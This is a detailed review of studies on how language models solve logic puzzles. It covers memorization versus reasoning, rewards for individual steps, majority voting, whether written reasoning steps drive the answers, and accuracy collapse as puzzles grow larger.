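Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, questions how solid the evidence is. Estimates for different numbers of attempts, such as 64 and 65, come from the same recorded answers, so the points on such a curve are not independent evidence, and two curves can cross by chance. Yang required statistical support for both the trained model's lead at few attempts and its deficit at many. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, only one narrowly met this standard, and none did after correcting for the number of models tested.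 Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison. An 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6 per cent of one base model's answers but only 12.2 per cent of its trained counterpart's, and cut-off answers count as wrong.

Some crossings still appeared under better measurement, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems. Two small trained models fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, while two larger ones showed no reliable loss. Training made hard problems easier on average, but between 2 and 3 per cent of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve became unsolvable. For example, the base model had solved each of two competition problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

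None of this work used logic puzzles, and Knights and Knaves would be a poor test of the question because random guesses succeed too often over many attempts. With eight people, a guess is right one time in 256. The untrained *Logic-RL* model's accuracy of 0.01 is not far above that rate, so repeated attempts alone could not show whether it had a weak ability to solve such puzzles or almost none. The distinction matters less for consistency, because a model that solves a puzzle once in a hundred attempts is not a consistent solver but may become one even if training only improves its odds.

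### Rewarding each new deduction

A reward for the final answer treats a lucky guess and a sound proof alike. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, therefore rewarded individual steps. Their models write each step twice, in ordinary language and as a formal statement, and during training a conventional solver checks the formal version. A step is valid if the clues and the rules of the puzzle imply it. It is novel if, in addition, the earlier steps don't already imply it and it doesn't merely restate a clue. Suppose a model working on the running example has just written "B is a knave". Its next step might be any of these:

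| Next step | Solver's classification |
|---|---|
| "A is a knight" | Valid and novel |
| "They are not both knights" | Valid, but already follows from the last step |
| "A and B are of different kinds" | Valid, but restates A's claim |
| "A is a knave" | Contradiction |

To classify the first step, the solver adds "A is a knave" to the clues and finds no solution, so the step is valid. It then removes the clues and finds that "B is a knave" alone allows A to be either kind, so the step is novel.

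Ali and colleagues report gains of up to 15 percentage points on ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles, compared with the best reward based only on outcomes. They also report that models solved up to 93 per cent of Knights and Knaves puzzles, and that solutions were shorter and had fewer contradictions. Both figures are the best among four models, and the work focuses on small models.

The definitions have two drawbacks. The model translates the clues into formal statements, so if it mistranslates one and the result still has a single solution, the solver will accept deductions from the wrong puzzle. A false assumption, such as "B is a knight" in line 1 of the search, also counts as a contradiction if the model writes it as a formal step. The reward therefore favours direct deduction over trial and error, unless the model keeps its assumptions in the ordinary-language part.

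### What voting repairs

Without any further training, a system can make several attempts and return the most common answer. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the chance that at least three of five independent attempts are right is

$$\binom{5}{3}0.8^3\,0.2^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.8^4\,0.2 + 0.8^5 = 0.942$$

If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote over 15 independent attempts is correct 99.6 per cent of the time. But if the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, a vote over five attempts lowers its accuracy to 32 per cent, because voting favours whichever answer is more common. Voting works better on logic puzzles because they have many possible wrong answers. If a model solves an eight-person puzzle 40 per cent of the time, a large vote will still pick the correct answer as long as the model's errors are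 scattered over the other 255 combinations.

Voting can't correct errors that the attempts share, because more votes would only make the shared wrong answer more certain to win. The attempts shared errors on the problems that became unsolvable in Yang's study. Over 99 per cent of them ended normally with an answer, and on each problem they converged on one wrong answer, often the base model's most common one.

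Voting on single steps can keep errors from accumulating over a long solution. Meyerson and colleagues showed this in 2025 on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked a language model for one move at a time, sampled several answers, and accepted a move when it led the other answers by enough votes. It completed the puzzle without an error.

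If a system waits until one of two possible answers leads by *k* votes, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

where *p* is the chance that a single vote is right. With *p* at 99.9 per cent and no voting, a million moves would contain about a thousand errors. With *k* = 3, the chance of even one error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1 per cent, provided that the errors are independent.

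This tested how reliably the model could carry out a strategy given in the prompt. A logic puzzle is harder to divide up. Several deductions may be valid at the same point, so votes would be split even if every attempt was correct. The system would first have to choose which cell or person to consider next, and that choice caused most of the errors in Shah and colleagues' Sudoku model.

### Whether the steps produce the answer

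So far this account has assumed that the model gets its answer from the steps it writes. The model might instead compute the answer in its layers and then write a plausible justification. Two findings give good reason to take this possibility seriously. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which prompts with incorrect worked examples still improved a model's answers. In Pan and colleagues' weakest test, the trained models gave the right verdict on 99.8 per cent of formulas, but only 86.1 per cent of their written searches followed the rules throughout, so at least one formula in eight got the right verdict after a faulty search.

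In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers to write out the steps of a search algorithm before giving a path through a maze. They trained others on steps that belonged to a different maze. The second group did about as well as the first, and in some cases better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Written steps can evidently help even when they don't describe a search of the maze being solved. However, a path is itself a sequence of moves, so a model could still work through the maze one move at a time while writing its answer. It couldn't do this in a logic puzzle whose answer is only a name, such as that of the person who owns the zebra.

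An argument by He, Fan and colleagues shows how the task itself limits what a model can do without its written steps. If researchers replace the steps a model has written with filler that doesn't depend on them, the model has to answer from the question alone in a single pass. Whatever its training, its accuracy then can't exceed the best that any computation of fixed depth could achieve on that task. On the problem of combining rearrangements, that limit is no better than guessing once the input is long enough, again assuming the standard conjectures about circuits.

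The experiments match the theory closely. Small transformers that wrote the running result after each rearrangement solved sequences of up to 128 rearrangements without error. When the steps were replaced, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing. Models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also relied on their steps, scoring 71 to 80 per cent with them and falling to chance without them.

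Models that wrote only some of the running results, even at regular intervals, did no better than chance. Limited depth alone can't explain this, because a four-layer model could track about 30 rearrangements without writing anything. Training probably failed to teach the models to combine several rearrangements between one written result and the next.

Earlier researchers found that meaningless filler tokens can reproduce part of the benefit of written steps on some tasks. He, Fan and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict their result, because filler tokens give the network more positions to work with in parallel but no more rounds. Filler can therefore help the network count a hundred statements, but not follow a hundred house swaps.

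They also tested general reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics problems. They edited the finished steps and made the model answer at once. On MATH-500, replacing the steps with filler cost the models 52 to 60 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by no more than 4.5 points on any benchmark, but shuffling the individual tokens did as much damage as removing everything. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first part of its steps on 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the results were:

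| Share of the steps kept | Accuracy | Problems whose answer already appears in the kept part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

These results show that the models take their answers from the text, but they are weaker evidence that each line follows from the ones before it. Once the answer is somewhere in the text, the model only has to find and copy it, which explains why the order of the sentences hardly matters. To test the earlier steps, researchers have to change one and let the model continue from there.

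Yang did something similar with the problems that had become unsolvable. He gave the trained models up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base model and let them finish it. In most cases they still got the wrong answer. Correct steps in the text therefore don't always lead to a correct answer, at least on problems where training has strongly reinforced a particular mistake.

How far the objection applies probably depends on the size of the puzzle. A model may be able to solve a two-person puzzle in its layers, in which case its written steps could play no part in reaching the answer. It can't do this for a long chain of dependent deductions, so something in the text has to hold the intermediate results. Even then, as He, Fan and colleagues point out, their theorems don't require the steps to be an accurate or readable account of the computation. One could test this directly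 on the running example by changing line 4 to "B is a knight", deleting the lines before it and letting the model continue. If it goes on to conclude that both are knights, it is relying on the written line. If it writes that A's statement no longer fits and starts again, it is checking its text against the clues, and an occasional slip need not make the answer wrong.

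## Does success survive a changed puzzle?

Editing a model's written steps shows whether its answer depends on them. Editing the puzzle tests the solver as a whole. The main accounts make different predictions about what happens next:

| Change to the puzzle | Model that recalls whole puzzles | Model that joins familiar pieces | Model that follows a general procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | May not recognise the puzzle | Usually right | Right |
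| New wording or a new story | Often fails | Right if it knows the new phrases | Right unless it misreads a clue |
| One clue, so that the answer changes | Gives the old answer | Right if the new clue is of a familiar type | Gives the new answer |

Attention heads that find a rule regardless of which letters it contains should still work when the names change. Written steps should help most when a clue changes, because the model works from the new clue line by line. The account based on paths through representation space doesn't predict which answer the model will give.

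### Memorizing and learning together

The most thorough test of these predictions is the Knights and Knaves study by Xie and colleagues, which introduced the consistency ratio and the memorization score. Their program builds each person's statement as a tree. The leaves are simple claims such as "Jacob is a knave", and the branches combine them with "and", "or", "not", "if" or "if and only if". The trees have at most two levels, but they allow about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles. To change a puzzle's logic, the program replaces either a whole statement or a single leaf.

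In one of their examples, Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave," and Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight." Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. If Jacob instead says, "Oliver is a knave if and only if Jacob is a knight," Oliver has to be a knave, so the old answer is wrong. (Jacob could now be either, so this particular puzzle no longer has a unique solution.)

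The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B on puzzles of one size at a time, using 1,000 puzzles for each size from three to eight people and 200 for two people. They trained some models on only the puzzles and answers, and others on worked steps as well. After five passes through the data, GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all of its three-person and five-person training puzzles.

Many such successes disappeared when the logic changed, which is why the memorization score was about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles. Rewording did less damage, except that accuracy fell almost to zero when the puzzle said that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models failed to apply the new definition because they associate knights with honesty.

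But the same training also made the models better at puzzles they had never seen. The table shows this for GPT-4o-mini trained only on answers. The first row gives its accuracy before training, in per cent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| People in the training puzzles | 2 in test | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 63 | 42 | 34 | 17 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
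| 2 | +28 | +5 | +7 | +6 | +7 | −5 | +7 |
| 3 | +32 | +35 | +34 | +29 | +29 | +5 | +15 |
| 5 | +25 | +35 | +37 | +40 | +37 | +24 | +26 |
| 8 | +17 | +29 | +22 | +31 | +31 | +18 | +25 |

A model that had only stored three-person puzzles with their answers would have no stored answer for a six-person puzzle, so this transfer rules out simple recall as the whole explanation. The model could still be matching smaller pieces, since the same short deduction about two people can occur in a puzzle of any size. All the puzzles also come from one generator, and BERT's near-perfect scores on SimpleLogic showed how well a model can do by learning statistical patterns in a generator's output.

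The gains were larger with more data. Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, again with answers but no working. It then solved 52 per cent of new eight-person puzzles and about 90 per cent of those with four or five people. Ten thousand is a tiny fraction of the 10²⁴ possible puzzles, so very few test puzzles could have closely resembled a training puzzle. The model also wrote no working, so it had to do most of the deduction in its layers, helped at most by the part of the answer it had already written.

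These results are compatible with the high memorization scores because a changed training puzzle is effectively a new puzzle. A model that had memorized every training puzzle and could also work out half of all new ones would score 0.5. The score measures how many puzzles a model can solve only from memory, so a high score doesn't show that the model has no other method.

The trend during training supports this reading. As Llama trained for longer, its memorization score rose, but it failed the changed versions of a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 training puzzles, then fails the changed versions of 32 of them. Later it solves 90 and fails the changed versions of 54. Its score has risen from 0.32 to 0.54, but the share it fails after the change has fallen from 80% to 60%, and the number it solves both before and after has risen from 8 to 36.

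### Wrong answers and probes

If models improved by memorizing answers, training on wrong answers should not help them. Xie and colleagues changed each training puzzle's answer so that it gave the wrong kind for a random number of people, at least one. Llama still improved on new puzzles. When every answer in its training set of five-person puzzles was wrong, GPT-4o-mini didn't improve, and it got worse at easier puzzles. It improved when no more than half of the answers were wrong.

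The researchers suggest that Llama learned from the people whose kinds were still right. But if every number of switches is equally likely, an answer to a five-person puzzle is wrong about three people on average, so more labels are wrong than right. The labels still carry some information about relations, since they correctly show whether two people are of the same kind 60 per cent of the time. Llama may also have learned something more basic, such as giving a complete answer in the expected form. The result is good evidence that Llama does not rely on rote recall, but only weak evidence that it deduces its answers.

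The researchers ran the probe test on Llama models trained only on answers. For each puzzle size, they fitted a simple classifier to the hidden states for 200 correct and 200 incorrect statements about the puzzles. Its accuracy rose from about 60 per cent in the first layers to between 95 and 97 per cent around layer 14 of 32. Accuracy passed 85 per cent slightly later in the network for puzzles with more people, as one would expect if those puzzles need more computation.

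The peak is less impressive than it looks, because these figures measure how well the classifier fitted its own training examples. Each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, enough in principle to separate 400 examples however they are labelled. The comparison with the same model before it was trained on answers is more informative. The classifier did much worse on that earlier model, so the training had evidently made true and false statements easier to tell apart.

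Xie and colleagues conclude that the models memorize and learn to reason at the same time. The transfer results support this most strongly, though "reason" here could include combining familiar pieces. They found a similar mixture in logic grid puzzles, where a Qwen model memorized many training puzzles but also solved some new ones.

They also looked for a rule that determines which puzzles a model solves only from memory. For Llama, a classifier given the text of a three-person puzzle could distinguish these puzzles from consistently solved ones with an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier given Llama's hidden states reached 0.70. So the two groups differ, but nobody has found a clear rule that separates them, and the study does not explain how the ability to solve new puzzles develops.

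### Famous puzzles in disguise

Developers usually keep their training text secret, but it almost certainly contains the best-known puzzles. In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) therefore built a benchmark, Mystery Zebra, from two famous five-by-five grid puzzles, the "Zebra" and the "Einstein". They made 19 versions of each puzzle without changing its logic. Some versions only rephrase the clues. Others replace one or more of the five categories, such as drinks with hobbies, or keep the categories and replace the items, such as yellow with azure.

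Nine models attempted the puzzles, and each one's score was the share of cells it filled correctly. Placing the items at random gives 0.2 on average. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle, but their scores fell close to 0.2 when all five categories were replaced or when the old categories had new items. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 kept a high score with up to two new categories and declined with more. When only the items changed, it was still clearly better than chance.

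The GPT models' scores on the famous version therefore provide almost no evidence of whether they can solve a puzzle of that size. They may never have been able to solve one, in which case the disguise only kept them from retrieving a stored answer.

Most models did better on the rephrased Zebra puzzle than on the version found online, which we wouldn't expect if they were relying on simple recall. Beyer and Reed also used only three versions for each kind of replacement and left out answers in the wrong format, so small differences between models mean little.

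### Easier puzzles, worse answers

Mystery Zebra keeps a puzzle's difficulty the same. Making a famous puzzle easier is a stricter test of whether a model is recalling the answer, since any competent solver should do better on the easier version. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles by hand to make each answer obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles" (*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*).

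One of the original puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but proving this takes some work. The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and every chameleon ends up maroon.

For 64 puzzles with simple answers, the researchers also put the unpuzzle in a new setting, such as football fans who switch teams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The two sets of columns come from separate evaluations, so they aren't directly comparable.

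| Model | All 97: original | All 97: made trivial | 64: original | 64: made trivial | 64: trivial, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All ten models tested on the full set did worse on the trivial versions. Human graders found material wrongly carried over from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 answers, and 22 of those were wrong answers that reproduced the old solution almost exactly. Malek and colleagues call this "reasoning delirium". Sometimes the carried-over material did no harm. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 adapted the old impossibility proof, found that the contradiction no longer arose, and correctly answered "yes", though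 it missed the simple way to do it.

The way the team chose its puzzles exaggerates these effects, because it made the models do worse on the unpuzzles and better on the versions in new settings. The team told its editors to check that large models still failed on each unpuzzle, and to edit it again if the models succeeded. For the new settings, the team had o1 or a Gemini model write the versions, and kept only those that the same model then answered correctly. For o3, the gain from a new setting is about three puzzles, so it may be due to chance or selection. The reproduced solutions are better evidence of recall, because difficulty alone wouldn't explain why a model wrote out the proof for a different question.

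In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, each with a new answer. They report that leading models were close to perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 got 59.7 per cent right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4 and GPT-4o 29.5. GPT-4o solved only three variants that o3 missed, while o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed. This fits the prediction that longer written steps help with a changed clue, although the two models also differ in other ways. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the expected one, even if it was also plausible.

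These models are no longer current. A more recent study, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one of its 30 riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the changed version he leaves on Monday, so Friday is just the day he arrived. Each model answered every question ten times.

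| Group | Original riddles right | Riddles with the trick removed right |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

On the changed riddles, 90.8 per cent of the models' errors came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop in accuracy. The researchers also tested memorization by giving each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the changed version. This is the clearest evidence that memorization causes some of the errors.

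But Fascendini and colleagues ran all the models without extended reasoning and asked for only a one-sentence explanation. Their results show that recall still interferes with quick answers from 2026 models, but not how often it would interfere if the models wrote out long reasoning steps. Riddles that depend on wordplay also require less deduction than logic puzzles.

### Could the model be correcting a typing error?

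A person who sees a famous riddle with one odd word may assume that the writer made a mistake, and answer the riddle they know. If a model does the same, its wrong answer comes from a guess about what the user meant, not from an inability to deduce. One model's response to a variant in Phantom Recall gives this some support. In the original puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all of them "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. The model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", then answered 3/4. The wording is strange enough that a careful human might make the same correction.

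Other failures are harder to excuse this way. A well-known question describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely, because adding a condition can't raise a probability. In the unpuzzle, the description says that she is active in the feminist movement, and the second option no longer mentions being a bank teller, just being active in the movement. No single typing error would produce both changes, yet o1 chose "bank teller" and explained the classic fallacy.

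A model should do better on an unpuzzle moved to a new setting, such as from chameleons to football fans, because it no longer resembles the familiar riddle. This is true whether the model had been reciting the old solution or correcting a supposed typing error. The comparison therefore shows that familiarity causes some of the failures, but it can't distinguish between the two reasons. The human scores on the riddles don't help either, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the remaining participants had no familiar version to restore.

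Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested this more directly by telling five open models not to use memorized solutions or assume "standard" interpretations. Accuracy rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the best model still reached only 56.4 per cent. If the models had mainly been correcting supposed errors in the wording, and had followed this instruction, the gain should have been much larger. The new prompt also told them to read the puzzle twice, work step by step and check the answer, so the improvement may have had another cause. None of these studies ran the cleaner test of adding only a sentence saying that the wording is intentional.

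The objection hardly applies to Xie and colleagues' logic changes, because one statement in a random puzzle is as plausible as another. It applies even less to Mystery Zebra, where the disguised clues keep the same logic and contain no mistake to correct.

### Mapping a new puzzle onto a known one

*Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) describes a third possibility besides recalling an old puzzle or working out the new one. A model may recognise that a new puzzle has the same structure as a familiar one and apply the familiar method to the new details. The paper calls this pattern-based reasoning and treats memorization as its extreme case, in which the model has seen the same puzzle before. Pattern-based reasoning gives the right answer after a change of names or story, and often after a change of numbers, so a model that uses it passes many tests that it would fail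 by recall alone.

The study used the Muddy Children puzzle. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. A parent announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether the children know if they are muddy themselves. Suppose exactly two children are muddy. Each of them sees one muddy forehead and can't answer in round 1. A lone muddy child would have seen no mud and known at once. Since nobody knew in round 1, both muddy children can work out in round 2 that they are muddy.

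This argument leads to a simple formula. If the announcement says that at least *q* children are muddy, a muddy child who sees *s* others with mud first knows in round

$$r = s - q + 2$$

A model that has learned the formula can solve the puzzle for any numbers without considering what each child thinks. It can also solve a version about gymnasts who know everyone's results but their own, if it recognises that the structure is the same.

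Gabay and colleagues tested nine models on 1,400 puzzles about ten people, using three classic stories and four of their own. The formula works in half the puzzles, where everyone sees everyone else, but not in the other half, where each person sees a random selection of the others. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know" at the point where the person they represented could first work out the answer.

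When the formula applied, most of the models that did well on the classic stories also solved the new ones, a much better result than would be expected from recall and better than earlier studies of changed wording had found. When people saw different selections, every model's accuracy fell sharply. On these puzzles, GPT-5-nano did better with the classic stories, while GPT-5 did better with the new ones, perhaps because a classic story led it to use a method that no longer worked.

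A small example shows why the formula fails. A, B and C know that at least two of them have a mark. A can see only B, B can see only C, and C can see only A, and all three know this. In fact A and C have marks and B doesn't.

| Person | What they see | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B has no mark | Knows: yes | Knows: yes |
| B | C has a mark | Doesn't know | Knows: no |
| C | A has a mark | Doesn't know | Knows: yes |

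A knows at once because A and C must both have marks if B has none. B and C then learn from A's answer that B has no mark, and each can work out the rest. Under the formula, C would answer "Yes" in round 1, since C sees one mark and *q* is 2, but the correct answer is "I don't know".

A general procedure solves both kinds of puzzle by listing every combination of marks that fits the announcement, then removing those in which someone would have answered differently in an earlier round. Gabay and colleagues argue from the drop in accuracy that the models relied on reduction instead. They acknowledge that the second kind of puzzle is also inherently more complex. A model that followed the general procedure but sometimes made mistakes would do worse on it too.

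Separating these explanations requires some puzzles that are long but reducible to a familiar form, and others that are short but have no familiar structure. A long puzzle could have ten people who all see one another, nine marks, and an announcement that there is at least one mark. The general procedure starts with 1,023 combinations and has to track them into round 9, while the formula needs one subtraction. A short puzzle could be like the example with A, B and C, which has only four combinations and two rounds. Both sets would need unfamiliar stories and several attempts at each puzzle. A model that depends on reduction should solve the long puzzles and fail the short ones, often by giving the formula's answer. A model that follows the general procedure should do better on the short ones.

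## Does success survive a larger puzzle?

If a larger puzzle needs only more steps of the same kind, a correct procedure carried out without error will solve it, given enough time. A language model can still fail in at least three ways. It may make occasional mistakes, which compound over a longer chain of steps. It may reach the limit on how much text it can write. Or it may lack a method that small puzzles rarely require, such as making an assumption and retracting it after a contradiction. Accuracy falls with size in all three cases, so a drop in accuracy isn't enough to identify the cause.

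### How fast a logic grid grows

A logic grid puzzle with *N* houses and *M* attributes has a search space of

$$|S| = (N!)^M$$

Three houses with three attributes allow 6³ = 216 arrangements. Six houses with six attributes allow 720⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. A program checking a million arrangements per second would finish the small puzzle almost instantly but need about 4,400 years for the large one, although the grid grows only from 9 cells to 36.

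A deductive solver can rule out many arrangements at once. In a three-house puzzle, the clue "Arnold is in the third house" eliminates two thirds of them. The size of the search space is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty, and Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) added a second measure in *ZebraLogic*. They ran Z3, a conventional solver, 32 times on each puzzle and counted its conflicts, the points where it met a contradiction and had to backtrack. A puzzle that produces no conflicts can usually be solved by direct deduction.

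ZebraLogic has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each of 25 sizes from two-by-two to six-by-six. The program that generates them starts from a random solution, lists clues that are true of it, and removes clues while the solution stays unique. A model gets credit only if the whole grid is right. These are some of the first scores, in per cent, by size of search space:

| Model | Small (under 10³) | Medium (10³ to 10⁶) | Large (10⁶ to 10¹⁰) | Extra large (over 10¹⁰) |
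|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The o1 figures are slightly inflated because the researchers ran that model three times and kept the best result. Still, the top two models, both reasoning models, did far better than the others on all but the small puzzles. Among ordinary models, more weights helped only when the search space was below about a million possibilities. Lin and colleagues call the decline in accuracy as puzzles grow a "curse of complexity" and suggest that it reflects inherent limits.

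These models are now old. In June 2026 the best score on the ZebraLogic leaderboard for a model working without a solver was 91.7 per cent, from a version of o3-mini released in January 2025. Extra-large puzzles make up a fifth of the set, so o3-mini must have solved at least 58.5 per cent of them, even if it solved all the others. Much stronger models have come out since, and the leaderboard probably reflects who submitted scores more than what current models can do.

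Scores on another set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 3.0 per cent for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent by July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's "GPT-5.6 Series". In these puzzles the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. This tests finding a rule more than deducing from given rules, so the rise doesn't establish that models now solve large logic grids. But it is a reason to think that treating a low score from 2025 as a permanent limit is risky.

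### When the text runs out

Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, ran newer models on ZebraLogic. All of them are small enough to run on a single graphics card. These are their scores, in per cent, without a solver:

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 99.4 | 95.7 | 55.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 97.8 | 85.7 | 48.0 | 6.0 |
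| Magistral Small | 94.4 | 74.3 | 30.0 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9 | 61.1 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 92.2 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, so this does not necessarily show a collapse in deduction. The earlier reasoning model o1-preview had written about 5,300 hidden tokens per puzzle on average, so its typical solution would not have fitted.

The limit probably also explains the odd result in the last row, where Qwen3-30B Thinking, a reasoning model, did far worse than the Instruct version. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may lead a model to dwell on irrelevant details, but a simpler explanation is that the software cut off the Thinking version before it reached an answer.

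Two other results support that explanation. In *The Bicameral Model*, Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, room for about 32,000 tokens, and it solved 37.5 per cent of ZebraLogic. Skaisgiris and colleagues had measured 24.1 per cent under their shorter limit, though the set-ups may differ in other ways. With its long reasoning switched off, the model scored 4.9 per cent. Its 37.5 per cent is slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's original 36.2, which suggests that the older models were limited partly by how little they wrote.

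The other result comes from gpt-oss-20b when it only had to translate the clues for a conventional solver. It solved 33.5 per cent of the extra-large puzzles with a 4,096-token limit, and about 85 per cent of a new set of even larger puzzles with a 30,720-token limit. Since it did better on the larger puzzles, the lower limit had evidently held it back.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known claim that reasoning models break down once a puzzle reaches a certain size comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The answer to each is a list of moves, which a simulator checks.

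| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* discs between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | From about 7 or 8 discs (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line by sliding and jumping | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves | For example, at 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
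| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their agents over a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is present | 11 moves for 3 pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement | For DeepSeek R1, 4 blocks with greedy decoding and 30 with sampling |

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and wrote less. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models wrote more as puzzles grew, then began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. On the hardest puzzles, Claude often settled on an early wrong solution and never recovered.

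Giving the models an explicit algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because following instructions should take less work than finding a solution. They conclude that the models have not developed general problem-solving ability and are weak at carrying out exact steps.

They also found that a puzzle with a longer solution isn't always harder for a model. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in Hanoi but went wrong after about four in River Crossing. They suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would fit the explanation that models rely on familiar patterns. Each Hanoi move may also be easier to work out, because the smallest disc moves every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and the turns in between allow only one legal move with any other disc.

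### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, raised three objections. The most damaging was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross safely in a three-seat boat, so the test had marked models wrong on puzzles that nobody could solve. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles in a revised version. They point out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

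A second objection concerned the length of the answers. Lawsen estimates that a Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a list of moves for 12 or 13 discs would fill the 64,000 tokens available. That can't explain a collapse at 8 discs, where the list needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that models stop before they run out of tokens, quoting one output that said "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But stopping early would leave an incomplete list of legal moves, and Shojaee and colleagues report that with 8 discs the first error came at around move 40 of 255. The collapse also remained when they ran DeepSeek R1 with greedy decoding, so random sampling wasn't the main cause either.

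Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This is good evidence that the models had the method available, perhaps from the many copies of that program in their training text, but not that they could carry it out, because a computer would do that part. The result fits the finding that an algorithm in the prompt didn't help, since the models already had one and their trouble was in executing it.

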